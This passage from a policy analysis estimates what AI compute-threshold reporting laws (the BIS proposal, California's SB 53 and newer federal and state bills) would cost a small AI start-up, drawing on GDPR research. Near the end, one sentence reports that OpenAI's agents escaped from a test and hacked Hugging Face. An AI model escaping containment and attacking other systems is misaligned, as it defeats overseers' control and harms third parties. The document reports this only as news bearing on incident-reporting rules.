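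The start-up would also have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The bill drops California's requirement that somebody be hurt. Accessing, copying or modifying a frontier model's weights without authorization counts as an incident, so the start-up would have to report the departing engineer to Commerce. It would first have to detect what the engineer did, and if it lets every engineer download the weights, it might have trouble deciding which access was unauthorized.

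The fines make the bill much more threatening than SB 53. A frontier developer of any size could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If the start-up published its report 30 days late, the maximum would be $30 million, or one and a half times its annual revenue, even though the report is mostly a product description. A court could set a far smaller sum.

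Trahan's office explains that the commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The government would have to justify the order at a hearing. Violating an order could carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. The start-up has only one model, so even a provisional order could stop nearly all its sales.

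#### Growing into the large tier

A developer would check its size on the first day of each month. Once the Act had been law for a year, a firm that became large would have 90 days to publish a safety framework, hire an independent auditor and register with Commerce.

The registration mostly covers ownership. A private company has to name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the past five years, which for a start-up means its founders and main investors. It must also name three contacts and pay a fee. Developing or operating a frontier model without a current registration would cost $10,000 a day.

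Large developers would send Commerce a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Very large developers would also hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether their precautions are good enough, with a report at least every six months. Developers in the three tiers would not have to report a cluster's location or computing power.

The under secretary could raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them, and would have to review them at least every two years. This is a firmer commitment than BIS made in 2024, though a review could leave the thresholds unchanged.

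#### The revised version

As introduced in July, the bill would have stopped states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In the United States, the start-up would then have had to write one public report and meet one deadline for reporting incidents.

Trahan later revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that the new version does not override stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the bill. If the new version keeps the July tiers, the start-up would have to follow the federal rules as well as those of California, New York and probably Illinois. The rules would overlap, but the start-up would need to track several definitions of an incident and at least two deadlines.

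### The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and other federal bills

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his press release. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a licensing system in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, with the approval based partly on the work of independent verification organizations.

For a start-up with a single model, the wait for approval could matter more than the paperwork. A large company can keep selling its previous model while it waits. At $20 million a year, the start-up earns about $1.7 million a month, but if the new model is its first product, it earns nothing until it has a licence.

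The bipartisan SAFE AI Act would include safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The document refers to "frontier labs" but gives no revenue or computing threshold. Representative Don Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text, so a provision for small firms could be added.

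Under the discussion draft that followed, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any use, even internal use. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. For a start-up, this liability could be worse than any reporting duty, since one serious accident might cost more than the company is worth. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

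The draft also comes closest of the three major bills to regulating computing power directly. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, could make companies follow limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is the most obvious input, and the Center could hardly enforce a limit on it without knowing how much a developer used. But this duty would fall on developers. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three bills requires the owner of a cluster to report it because of its size.

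Two other bills would cover models based on what they can do. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the Office of Congressman Nathaniel Moran, describes a bill under which the Commerce Department would decide which capabilities make a model dangerous enough to cover. Developers of those models would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. As with Trump's voluntary testing scheme, a start-up could not tell from its chips and training time whether it was covered.

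The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, and pause the development of advanced AI, so the start-up would first have to find out whether it could legally train its model.

These federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress and may change the thresholds.

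### A threshold in megawatts

The federal bill closest to creating a list of large clusters is an environmental one. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes H.R. 9183, which Beyer introduced in June with Barragán as co-sponsor. The bill covers any AI computing facility, or connected group of facilities, with a peak load or rated capacity above 50 megawatts. Operators would report each facility's environmental impacts every year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which would publish the reports without confidential commercial information.

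This threshold is set in megawatts, so it doesn't depend on numerical precision. Half of Nvidia's 100-megawatt Rubin site would be right at the threshold at any precision, and an operator can find its power capacity in its electricity contract.

As chips improve, a cluster can also perform more operations per second before it reaches a fixed limit in megawatts, whereas a fixed limit in operations per second becomes stricter. A cluster at the 2024 threshold with Narvik's efficiency would use about 17 megawatts, so a small landlord housing one would be well below this bill's limit.

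The operator would have to report, so a start-up that rents chips would have nothing to file. The bill has no separate rules for small operators, but few small firms run a 50-megawatt site. If an operator didn't report, the EPA would first ask it to do so, and could impose a penalty once the report was six months late. The penalty would depend on the size of the facility and the length of the delay, but the bill sets no dollar amount.

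Europe already has a much lower threshold of this kind. EU energy rules require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy performance every year. That is roughly 600 H100s at the power consumption of the site in Marble. A European chip-rental start-up could easily operate that many, so this rule is a better example of a data-centre reporting duty that small firms actually face than the 2024 proposal is. The reports cover matters such as energy and water use, but not models.

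### California's December bills

On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27). According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large frontier developers would publish monthly reports showing how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would check the figures.

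Developers would therefore have to record how they used each part of their computing power throughout the month. A cluster's theoretical maximum would not be enough, because it is the same whether the chips are training a model or running one for customers. In this respect the bill requires more of developers than the 2024 proposal required of cluster owners, but it does not create a register of sites.

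The state would use the figures to slow AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain that the largest developers could spend only a set share of their computing power on frontier research and development, and would have to wait before using a new model to speed up that research. Both limits would begin on 1 April 2027. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

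The limits would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months, including staff pay, and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. The start-up meets the second condition but has spent about an eighth of that amount on its training run. It would also be exempt from the monthly reporting duty if "large" keeps its SB 53 meaning of more than $500 million in revenue. According to Focal News, Becker said the bill was aimed at the five fastest-moving labs and that the cost of the independent evaluation had not yet been determined.

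A second bill from the same day, AB 1 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is more important for start-ups. It would strengthen SB 53 with evaluators inside companies and tougher enforcement, and would lower the model threshold to 10^25 operations (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*).

At $3 per chip-hour, 10^25 operations cost about $10.5 million. A start-up could run them on 1,000 rented H100s in 146 days. Far more start-ups can raise $10 million for a training run than $105 million, so this change alone could bring in firms that no American law covers now.

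Mowshowitz, who endorses both bills, argues that their meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier labs. That may be true of the embedded evaluators and the limits on computing power, but SB 53 already puts its basic duties on every developer above the threshold. A lower threshold would extend those duties to smaller firms unless legislators write in an exemption. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that the legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027.

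## What a report costs to prepare

BIS estimated that firms reporting under the 2024 proposal would together spend 5,000 hours a year on it. If 15 firms reported, the most BIS expected, each would spend an average of about 333 hours a year, or 83 hours a quarter, which is just over two weeks of full-time work for one person.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not explain its estimate of 333 hours a year for an AI developer or convert it into dollars. It planned to collect the reports under an approval it already had for its industrial surveys, and argued in the Federal Register that the extra hours did not change that approval's overall cost estimate. The agency's *Supporting Statement* for a 2022 survey of microelectronics companies shows how it usually converts hours into dollars. It multiplied 16 hours per firm by $41.50, its figure for average hourly pay in the industry, to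 get a cost of $664 per firm. At the same rate, an AI developer's reports would cost about $13,800 a year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) evidently expected the AI reports to take much more work than its other surveys. Its notice extending the same approval, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, gives an average of 11 hours per response. A single quarterly AI report would take more than seven times as long.

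### Whether 333 hours is too low

Three trade groups told BIS that its estimate of the work was too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had surveyed its members, cited the technical complexity of the information and the number of teams that would have to work together on it. CCIA cited industry experience and wrote that the estimate "vastly underestimates" the work. SIIA also pointed to the complexity of the data, and worried that quarterly reports would particularly burden start-ups. All three wanted less frequent reports.

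None of them gave its own figure. This weakens their case, because some of SIIA's members had probably answered BIS's January 2024 survey and could have counted the hours. SIIA knew the survey in some detail. SIIA also asked for more open-ended questions, which BIS had kept to a minimum in the microelectronics survey because they usually take the longest to answer.

The lowest average that fits BIS's figures is 333 hours per firm, though the Chamber described that number as the maximum BIS expected. If only five firms had to report, the 5,000 hours would average 1,000 per firm. BIS may have started from the hours per firm and multiplied by 15, in which case 333 is its estimate for each firm, but it didn't show the calculation in the proposal.

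In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours a company would need in the first year. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, took the results as a sign that official estimates tend to be too low. For the BIS rule, though, one answer was below the official figure and another was only 14% above it. All three answers are guesses, because no chatbot had records of a firm preparing such a report.

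Rinehart also describes a more useful check, a 2018 review of 200 federal paperwork estimates by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO found that 76 of them, like BIS's, did not convert hours into dollars. Official estimates can also be badly wrong in either direction. One in the review was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

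Peko Wan, co-chief executive of the crypto-payments company Pundi X, estimated staff costs of $570,000 to $815,500 a year, according to PYMNTS's *Proposed Commerce Dept AI Rule Could Hike Costs for Small Businesses*. The article doesn't explain how she calculated this. Spread over 333 hours, even her lower figure would be about $1,700 an hour, so she was probably thinking of several full-time employees.

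Because the evidence is so thin, it makes sense to calculate the cost at both 333 and 3,330 hours. The higher figure is nearly three times the highest chatbot estimate and would keep one and a half people busy all year.

### A budget for one year

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives average hourly wages of $89.35 for lawyers, $71.20 for software developers and $63.71 for information security analysts. The Bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) shows that wages make up 69.9% of what private employers spend on labour, and benefits such as health insurance make up the rest. Dividing each wage by 0.699 therefore gives the full cost of an hour's work.

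BIS didn't divide its 333 hours among tasks, so the split in the table is an assumption. The table also uses the lawyer's rate for the time of the founder or executive who signs the report.

| Task | Hours | Cost per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review, including who owns the weights and what is confidential | 80 | $128 | $10,200 |
| Compute accounting, for past and planned training | 50 | $102 | $5,100 |
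| Describing security | 90 | $91 | $8,200 |
| Writing up red-team results | 90 | $102 | $9,200 |
| Sign-off | 23 | $128 | $2,900 |
| Total | 333 | $107 on average | $35,600 |

At ten times the hours, the total is $356,000. How the work is split between lawyers and security analysts makes little difference. The 333 hours would cost $42,600 if lawyers did all the work and $30,400 if security analysts did.

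The hourly rates matter more. They are national averages, and leading AI developers pay far more. The *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) from The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, uses a San Francisco salary of about €425,000 for a red-teaming researcher. That is roughly €204 an hour, twice the rate in the table.

A start-up may also have to hire outsiders for work that a large company gives to its own staff. Rinehart found a rate of $148 an hour for cybersecurity consultants, and law firms usually charge much more. If a start-up without a lawyer pays a firm $1,000 an hour for the 80 hours of legal review, its total rises to about $105,000, three times what a company with its own lawyers pays for the same report.

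Later years might be cheaper, though. California's official economists, whose work Rinehart discusses, assumed that the privacy risk assessments required by new state rules would cost 15–30% as much in later years as in the first. A start-up that trained one large model and then spent a year selling it might see a similar drop if BIS accepted a simple notification that nothing had changed. A developer that trained new models continually would save less.

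BIS also made its estimate in 2024, and AI can now do much more of this work. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI systems to run tests on models, compile the results into reports and watch for incidents, all at low cost. If AI halved the hours for compute accounting, security and red-team results, the total would fall from $35,600 to about $24,400. Legal review and sign-off would be harder to cut, because the official who certifies the report needs to know it is true.

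### Doing the work that the report describes

The budget covers only writing the report. O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish administrative costs, such as paperwork, from substantive costs, such as redesigning a product to meet a standard. The 2024 proposal directly imposed only administrative costs, but it might also have led a start-up to red-team its model for the first time, because BIS would ask about red-teaming.

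The Future Society's figures give an idea of what this would cost. It assumed that testing a model trained with 10^24 operations would take five extra employees (two researchers and three operations and legal staff) three months and cost €362,500. It increased the time by a third for each tenfold increase in computation, because more capable models take longer to test. At 10^26 operations, internal testing would cost about €644,000, and outside evaluators another €410,000.

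Testing therefore costs €1.05 million. Even at one dollar to the euro, that is about 30 times the $35,600 cost of writing the report. The Future Society called its numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations and meant them to be on the high side. They would have to be wrong by a large factor for writing the report to cost more than testing.

A start-up can also describe its weak protection of model weights in an afternoon, but fixing it may require hiring someone. An information security analyst on the average wage costs about $190,000 a year with benefits, more than five times the cost of preparing the whole report if it takes 333 hours.

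These sums count as a cost of reporting only if the firm would not have spent them anyway. The largest developers already have red teams and security staff, so they would pay only for the writing. A start-up might pay for the testing too, though it would also get a safer model. A critic who includes the €1.05 million in the cost of a report should say that most of it is for testing.

### The budget for three firms

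The table applies the budget to developers with annual revenues of $20 million, $400 million and $50 billion. The smallest developer is the start-up that trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The cluster in the table is exactly at the threshold, and its $1.6 billion figure is Epoch AI's estimate for CoreWeave's site in Norway.

| Annual revenue | 333 hours ($35,600), share of revenue | 333 hours, share of cluster cost | 3,330 hours ($356,000), share of revenue | 3,330 hours, share of cluster cost |
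|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 0.18% | 0.002% | 1.8% | 0.02% |
| $400 million | 0.009% | 0.002% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| $50 billion | 0.00007% | 0.002% | 0.0007% | 0.02% |

If a report cost every firm the same amount, the start-up would spend 2,500 times as large a share of its revenue on it as the largest firm, which has 2,500 times the start-up's revenue. In practice, a company with ten models and twenty data centres has more to describe. But even if the largest firm needed 3,330 hours and the start-up only 333, the start-up's share would still be 250 times as large.

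The results are similar when measured in staff time. A firm of 30 people works about 62,400 hours a year. BIS's figure of 333 hours is 0.5% of that, and ten times that figure is 5.3%. By one estimate that O'Keefe and Frazier cite, the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. BIS's figure would therefore be well within the ordinary range for a small firm, but the tenfold figure would be about four times the average for all regulation combined.

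The deadline could also be a greater burden than the cost. At 3,330 hours a year, each quarterly report takes about 833 hours, and BIS allowed 30 days to answer its questions, so nearly five people would have to work on the answers full-time. This would barely affect a company with thousands of employees, but a 30-person start-up would lose about a sixth of its staff for a month every quarter. If those people would otherwise have been improving the model, the firm loses more than their wages.

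#### Why the price of computing limits the effect

A firm must spend heavily on chips to cross the cluster threshold. A report would have to cost $16 million to reach even 1% of the cost of a $1.6 billion cluster. That would pay for about 150,000 hours of work, or 450 times BIS's estimate.

The comparison slightly understates the relative cost of reporting, because a firm buys a cluster once but reports on it every year. If the cluster lasts five years, it costs $320 million a year, and a report that takes 3,330 hours costs 0.11% of that. This is still too little to determine whether anyone buys a cluster. A company that only rents out chips might spend 10 hours a quarter confirming its address and computing power, which would cost about $4,300 a year.

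The start-up rents its chips, so the $126 million it spent on its training run is a better measure of what it can afford than the price of a cluster. The report costs 0.03% of that amount if it takes 333 hours to prepare, and 0.28% if it takes ten times as long. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at around $100 million, which would give nearly the same percentages.

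In the worst case, the start-up needs 3,330 hours, pays outside lawyers $1,000 an hour for their share, and red-teams its model for the first time. The report and the testing then cost about $1.05 million each, or $2.1 million in total. That is 1.7% of the cost of the training run but more than 10% of a year's revenue. Investors who had put up $126 million for the run could probably find the money. The start-up would have more trouble paying from its own sales, especially if the report was due every year and the investment came only once.

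The cost of reporting is small relative to the cost of training only if the threshold stays high. Training with 10^25 operations, the level proposed in California's AB 1, costs about $10.5 million. A report like the one BIS wanted would add 0.34% to that if it took 333 hours, as BIS estimated, and 3.4% if it took ten times as long. At 10^23 operations, where the EU's lowest tier for general-purpose models begins, the computing costs about $105,000, and the same report would add a third even on BIS's estimate.

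### Published estimates for other laws

#### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The Future Society published the only estimate found for these duties. It added €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system to the cost of testing, for a total of about €0.82 million for a model trained with 10^24 operations and €1.41 million for one trained with 10^26. It called these costs negligible, at 1.34% and 0.07% of the total investment in the model.

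Those percentages are a poor guide for start-ups. The Future Society assumed that a developer buys its chips, which brings the total investment to nearly €2 billion at 10^26 operations. For every model size, it also added €41 million for a year of staff costs, half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022. That is two-thirds of the investment at 10^24 operations. A start-up that rents its chips and employs 30 people spends far less, so the same compliance cost is a much larger share of its investment.

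If we count a euro as a dollar, €1.41 million is about 1.1% of the cost of the start-up's $126 million training run. That percentage is 16 times The Future Society's, although the compliance cost is the same. The compliance cost is also about 7% of the start-up's revenue.

The estimate dates from December 2023 and is based on the European Parliament's draft of the law, which would have required every developer of such a model to test it with independent experts and set up a quality management system. The final Act requires developers to test for systemic risk only in the upper tier, and has no general requirement for a quality management system in either tier. However, The Future Society didn't include the cost of the upper tier's incident reports.

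These changes matter most for a small developer in the lower tier. Of the €360,000, The Future Society attributed about €330,000 to the quality management system and €20,000 to €30,000 to technical documentation. A start-up pays about $1.05 million to rent chips for a training run of 10^24 operations. The original €0.82 million would have been nearly as much as the start-up spends on computing, but documentation alone would cost 2–3% as much. The start-up would still have to pay for a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

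#### New York and California

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, June 2025) again used chatbots to estimate the cost of the RAISE Act. The estimates were 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At the average rate in the budget above, the first year would cost between $114,000 and $301,000.

These figures have the same weakness as his chatbot estimates for BIS, and they are also based on an earlier version of the bill. That version required yearly outside audits and five years of detailed testing records, and it banned the release of unreasonably risky models. The legislature has since brought the act into line with California's, so even the lowest estimate is probably too high for the start-up.

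There appears to be no published cost estimate for SB 53. If the start-up spent 40 hours a year on its short public report and a procedure for spotting incidents, the cost would be about $4,300, or 0.02% of its revenue. The 40 hours are a guess, but compliance would have to take around 1,900 hours a year to cost 1% of revenue.

#### Figures for high-risk AI systems

Much larger cost estimates for the EU AI Act often appear in debates about start-ups. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), for example, cites figures suggesting that complying could make up as much as 17% of an AI system's total cost, or up to €400,000 for some types of system.

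Those estimates cover systems that companies build and sell for particular uses, and the highest are for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. Such systems need, among other things, a quality management system and a formal check before sale, whether or not the company trained the underlying model. A developer that trains a general-purpose model has different duties. Applying the 17% to the start-up's training run would give a compliance bill of $21 million, 15 times The Future Society's estimate for a model of that size. A start-up that sells hiring software may well face the costs for high-risk systems, but it would face them regardless of how much computing it used.

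## What is known about the effect on start-ups

No start-up ever filed a report under the 2024 Commerce proposal, so there is no record of how the duty affected start-ups. People who expected harm relied on what investors and trade groups said at the time and on how other compliance duties had affected young companies. California's SB 53 now adds nearly a year of experience with a threshold that is in force.

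### What investors and trade groups said

In December 2023, a few weeks after Biden signed his order, Esube Bekele told a conference that there was "a fear from the smaller startups". Bekele oversees AI investments at In-Q-Tel, which invests public money in technology companies for US intelligence agencies. He mentioned the order's reporting requirement and asked, "Would that be too much?"

The Washington Times (2024) reported the remark with the claim that start-ups expected the order to crush their businesses before they got going. That claim is much stronger than the quoted remark, in which Bekele relayed what others had told him, named no company, and phrased the point about reporting as a question.

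In-Q-Tel wants the start-ups it backs to do well, but the agencies that fund it might have found the reports useful. This probably makes Bekele a more neutral witness than a private investor would be.

When he spoke, no known model had passed the general training threshold. The first to do so, Grok-3, came more than a year later from one of the world's best-funded developers. The start-ups may have been thinking about models they hoped to train, or they may never have calculated whether their models would reach the threshold.

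In October 2024, SIIA warned BIS that quarterly reports might particularly burden "emerging start-ups and businesses eager to leverage AI", including those serving national security agencies. A business that uses AI would have had to report only if it also trained a very large model or held a very large cluster, and SIIA did not name a start-up that expected to cross either threshold. Its members include academic publishers, education companies and financial data firms, and the less frequent reports it wanted would also have reduced the work for its largest members.

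A similar doubt applies to the crypto-payments executive whose cost estimate PYMNTS reported, because nothing in the article suggests that her company was about to train a frontier model.

The Washington Times also quoted Eric Sheridan, an equity analyst at Goldman Sachs, who made the more general argument that early regulation may favour large, well-capitalized companies because they can absorb the costs of building models, computing and compliance. Large companies can absorb all three more easily. But a firm at the training threshold would spend thousands of times as much on computing as on a report, based on BIS's estimate of the hours a report takes, so the cost of computing does far more to keep small firms out.

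Statements like these are decent evidence that some founders were worried. They don't establish how many start-ups a threshold would catch or what compliance would cost them, and nobody can check an unnamed firm's complaint against the number of chips it rents. If even one start-up had published its total training compute and the hours it expected to spend on reporting, those figures would have been more useful than all of these statements.

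No such start-up came forward, but this is weak evidence about the effect on start-ups. A company with 30 employees rarely has anyone whose job is to write to BIS, and its founder may not want to criticize an agency that could soon be sending it questions. Founders also join trade groups partly so that the group will comment on their behalf.

### Venture investment after Europe's data-protection law

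Economists know much more about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It took effect on 25 May 2018 and applies to companies anywhere that process the personal data of people in the EU. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) examines how the law affected investment in young technology firms. It uses records of venture deals from January 2014 to April 2019 to compare the change in the EU with the change in the United States. The comparison removes the effect of any boom or slump that affects both places equally, so the remaining difference may be the effect of the law.

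*GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports that EU ventures made 26.1% fewer deals a month than the comparison with American ventures would predict. The fall was 30.3% for ventures up to three years old, 34% for early-stage deals, and about 31% for firms whose business depended heavily on data. The effect was larger for consumer businesses than for those that sell to other companies.

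This is the best evidence that a digital regulation can hurt start-ups more than established firms, but the method may exaggerate the effect. If an investor moves ten deals from Berlin to Boston because of the law, the EU loses ten deals and the United States gains ten, so the gap between them grows by twenty. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so diverted money is less likely to explain most of the fall. The data also stop less than a year after the law took effect, and the fall was larger in the first six months than in the next six.

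*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, a working paper by Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), acknowledges support for Wagman from a group called Data Catalyst. A press release on PR Newswire promoted the findings as a warning for American privacy laws. It also said that the average amount raised per deal had fallen by 33.8%, and that the long-run effect was unclear. If both figures applied to the same deals, total funding would have fallen by about half relative to the United States, and it is hard to believe that a privacy law caused the whole decline.

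Little of the GDPR's effect on start-ups should carry over to a reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second for clusters or 10^26 operations for training. The GDPR restricts what a company may do with data, which was the product for many start-ups, whereas a reporting rule leaves a developer free to build and sell the same model. The GDPR also reached nearly every start-up with European users. With a compute threshold, investors can see from a business plan whether a company intends to spend $100 million on one training run and so might have to report.

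The argument about uncertainty applies better to reporting thresholds. Jia suggested that some investors held back because they could not tell what regulators in different EU countries would accept as compliance. The 2024 proposal was similarly unclear on points such as which numerical precision counted and who possessed a cluster. An investor in a chip-rental company near the threshold might reasonably have waited for the final rule.

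Nobody could repeat the study for a compute threshold, because it needs many deals. If the number of start-ups raising money each year for training runs above 10^26 operations fell from ten to seven, that would be a larger percentage drop than the one in Europe, but it could easily be chance.

### Apps that left and apps that never came

A second study of the GDPR, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), reported even larger effects. It tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that the rate of new app launches fell by 47.2%.

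The first finding is doubtful. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was clearing out its store at the time. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove apps not updated for recent versions of Android. The number of apps then dropped by 116,654 in one day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store showed no comparable fall. Janßen and colleagues considered changes in Google's policies but concluded that they came too early or too late to explain the exits.

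The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss. Janßen and colleagues show that both Google's and Apple's app stores gained about 200,000 apps a quarter until the middle of 2017, and that the number had halved on both by late 2018. Google's removal of apps from its own store cannot explain the fall at Apple. However, the law applied worldwide, which left no unaffected group of developers for comparison, so another cause common to both stores could have contributed.

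They also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. Of these, 85% complained of administrative burdens, 48% of additional costs and 36% of not knowing the details of the law. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. The survey could reach only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the damage. Still, the debate about compute thresholds lacks this kind of evidence, which covers firms' actions as well as their fears.

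The study mainly argues that nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a law that discourages half of all new apps also discourages some that would have become hits. The data support this, since the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total.

This argument holds when each attempt is cheap and compliance is a large part of its cost. Someone whose app earns a few hundred euros a year may delete it instead of spending a weekend on a privacy policy. A developer using 10^26 operations has already persuaded investors to pay for more than $100 million of computing, and no investor will abandon that investment over a report that costs a fraction of 1% as much. Few companies invest on this scale, so the rule cannot deter a large number of experimental projects.

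The app study by Janßen and colleagues therefore offers little support to critics of the 2024 proposal, but it is more relevant to much lower thresholds. At the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 operations, a training run costs about as much as one engineer's salary, and a young company might try several to see which works. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed limit of 16 H100s would affect even more such experiments. Critics of these lower thresholds have some grounds for citing the study.

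### Compliance costs by size of firm

Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* estimates the share of their wage bills that American firms spend on complying with regulation in general. The published article finds that this share is highest for firms with around 500 employees, about 47% higher than for the smallest firms and 18% higher than for the largest.

Trebbi and Zhang wrote the working paper with Michael Simkovic. According to a research brief on the paper for the Cato Institute, they used a federal database of the tasks in each occupation to judge how much of a job consists of regulatory work, then combined this with wage and employment data for about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average firm spends 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance by their narrowest definition and 3.33% by their broadest, which includes tax work.

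The share falls for firms with more than 500 employees because large companies can give the work to specialists and spread the fixed cost of their salaries over more staff. Small firms lack this advantage, but legislators exempt them from many rules, a practice the Cato brief calls regulatory tiering. The study found no sign that lenient enforcement explains the pattern.

A small AI developer would benefit from lighter reporting requirements only if the law covering it had tiers. The 2024 proposal had none, so a start-up above the threshold would have had to file the same reports as Google. SB 53 has tiers, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described amendments that required a less demanding transparency report from developers with revenue below $500 million.

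If the general pattern holds for AI, a tiered law will be hardest on firms that have just grown into the upper tier. AI companies can earn a great deal with few employees, so a developer might pass $500 million in revenue with only a few hundred staff. It would then have to produce the same documents as a company a hundred times its size, without a comparable compliance department.

The study does not separately measure the cost of setting up a compliance system, such as the time spent learning the rules, which could be most of the work for a start-up writing its first report. It also leaves out payments to outside lawyers and consultants. In industry surveys, these payments make up only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but the share would be much larger for a start-up with no lawyer of its own.

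The Kenan Institute's *Up to Code* reports another estimate, that federal paperwork takes up the equivalent of 3.2% of total working hours in an average year. For a firm of 30 people, that would be about 2,000 hours, or six times what BIS expected an AI developer to spend on the reports. If BIS was roughly right, the reports would have added modestly to the firm's usual paperwork, but if its estimate was ten times too low, they would have taken more time than all the firm's other federal paperwork combined.

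### What has happened in California

No small developer appears to have said publicly that SB 53 covers it. According to a JD Supra article on the law, few companies have disclosed training a model above the threshold.

The state has not published figures either. Its Office of Emergency Services and attorney general do not have to begin their anonymized reports until 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). The reports may contain little about start-ups. If only one or two small developers had reported incidents, the state might have to omit their size to keep them anonymous.

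There is more public evidence about large developers, because they have to publish their safety frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of these documents and found that twelve developers had issued one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Only Cohere and Magic could be considered small, and both published their frameworks before SB 53 became law.

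Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, issued its safety policy in July 2024. The policy's commitments begin when a model scores 50% on a test of programming skill and do not depend on computing power. So at least one start-up wrote a safety framework when no American law required it. This example does not show how many hours the work took or whether the policy would meet California's requirements. By September 2026, neither Magic nor Cohere had issued a second numbered version.

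Keeping such a document up to date can take real work. Anthropic issued a separate compliance framework in December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, and had revised it three times by the end of July. However, Zhu found no public explanation from xAI for any of the four revisions of its framework, the latest in June 2026. Since January, California has required large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. Some large companies seem to be spending very little on this duty.

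Zhu left out documents about individual models, so none of this covers compliance by the lower tier, which must produce only a short report on each model. A small developer could have published its report on its website in March without the report being counted.

Incident reports also seem to be rare. In the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state decided that this did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). If a case like that does not have to be reported, a start-up can expect to go years without having to report anything. The only known lawsuit involving compliance with the law is against OpenAI.

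There also appears to be no public survey from 2025 or 2026 of what compute thresholds have cost AI start-ups or led them to change. The experience so far is consistent with the law barely affecting small developers, but without survey data it is equally consistent with a few of them paying for legal advice without publicizing it.

Opposition to such laws has softened. The American Enterprise Institute, for which Rinehart wrote his warnings about their cost, published a report in October that calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for regulating AI. CSIS found that Illinois's new law requires outside evaluation of models, which California leaves optional. If small developers have to pay for these evaluations, their costs will be much higher than in California.

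### Effects on firms below the thresholds

A reporting rule can affect companies that never have to report. Critics could point to higher cloud prices, questions from customers, nervous investors, and firms that limit their computing capacity to stay under a threshold.

#### Cloud prices

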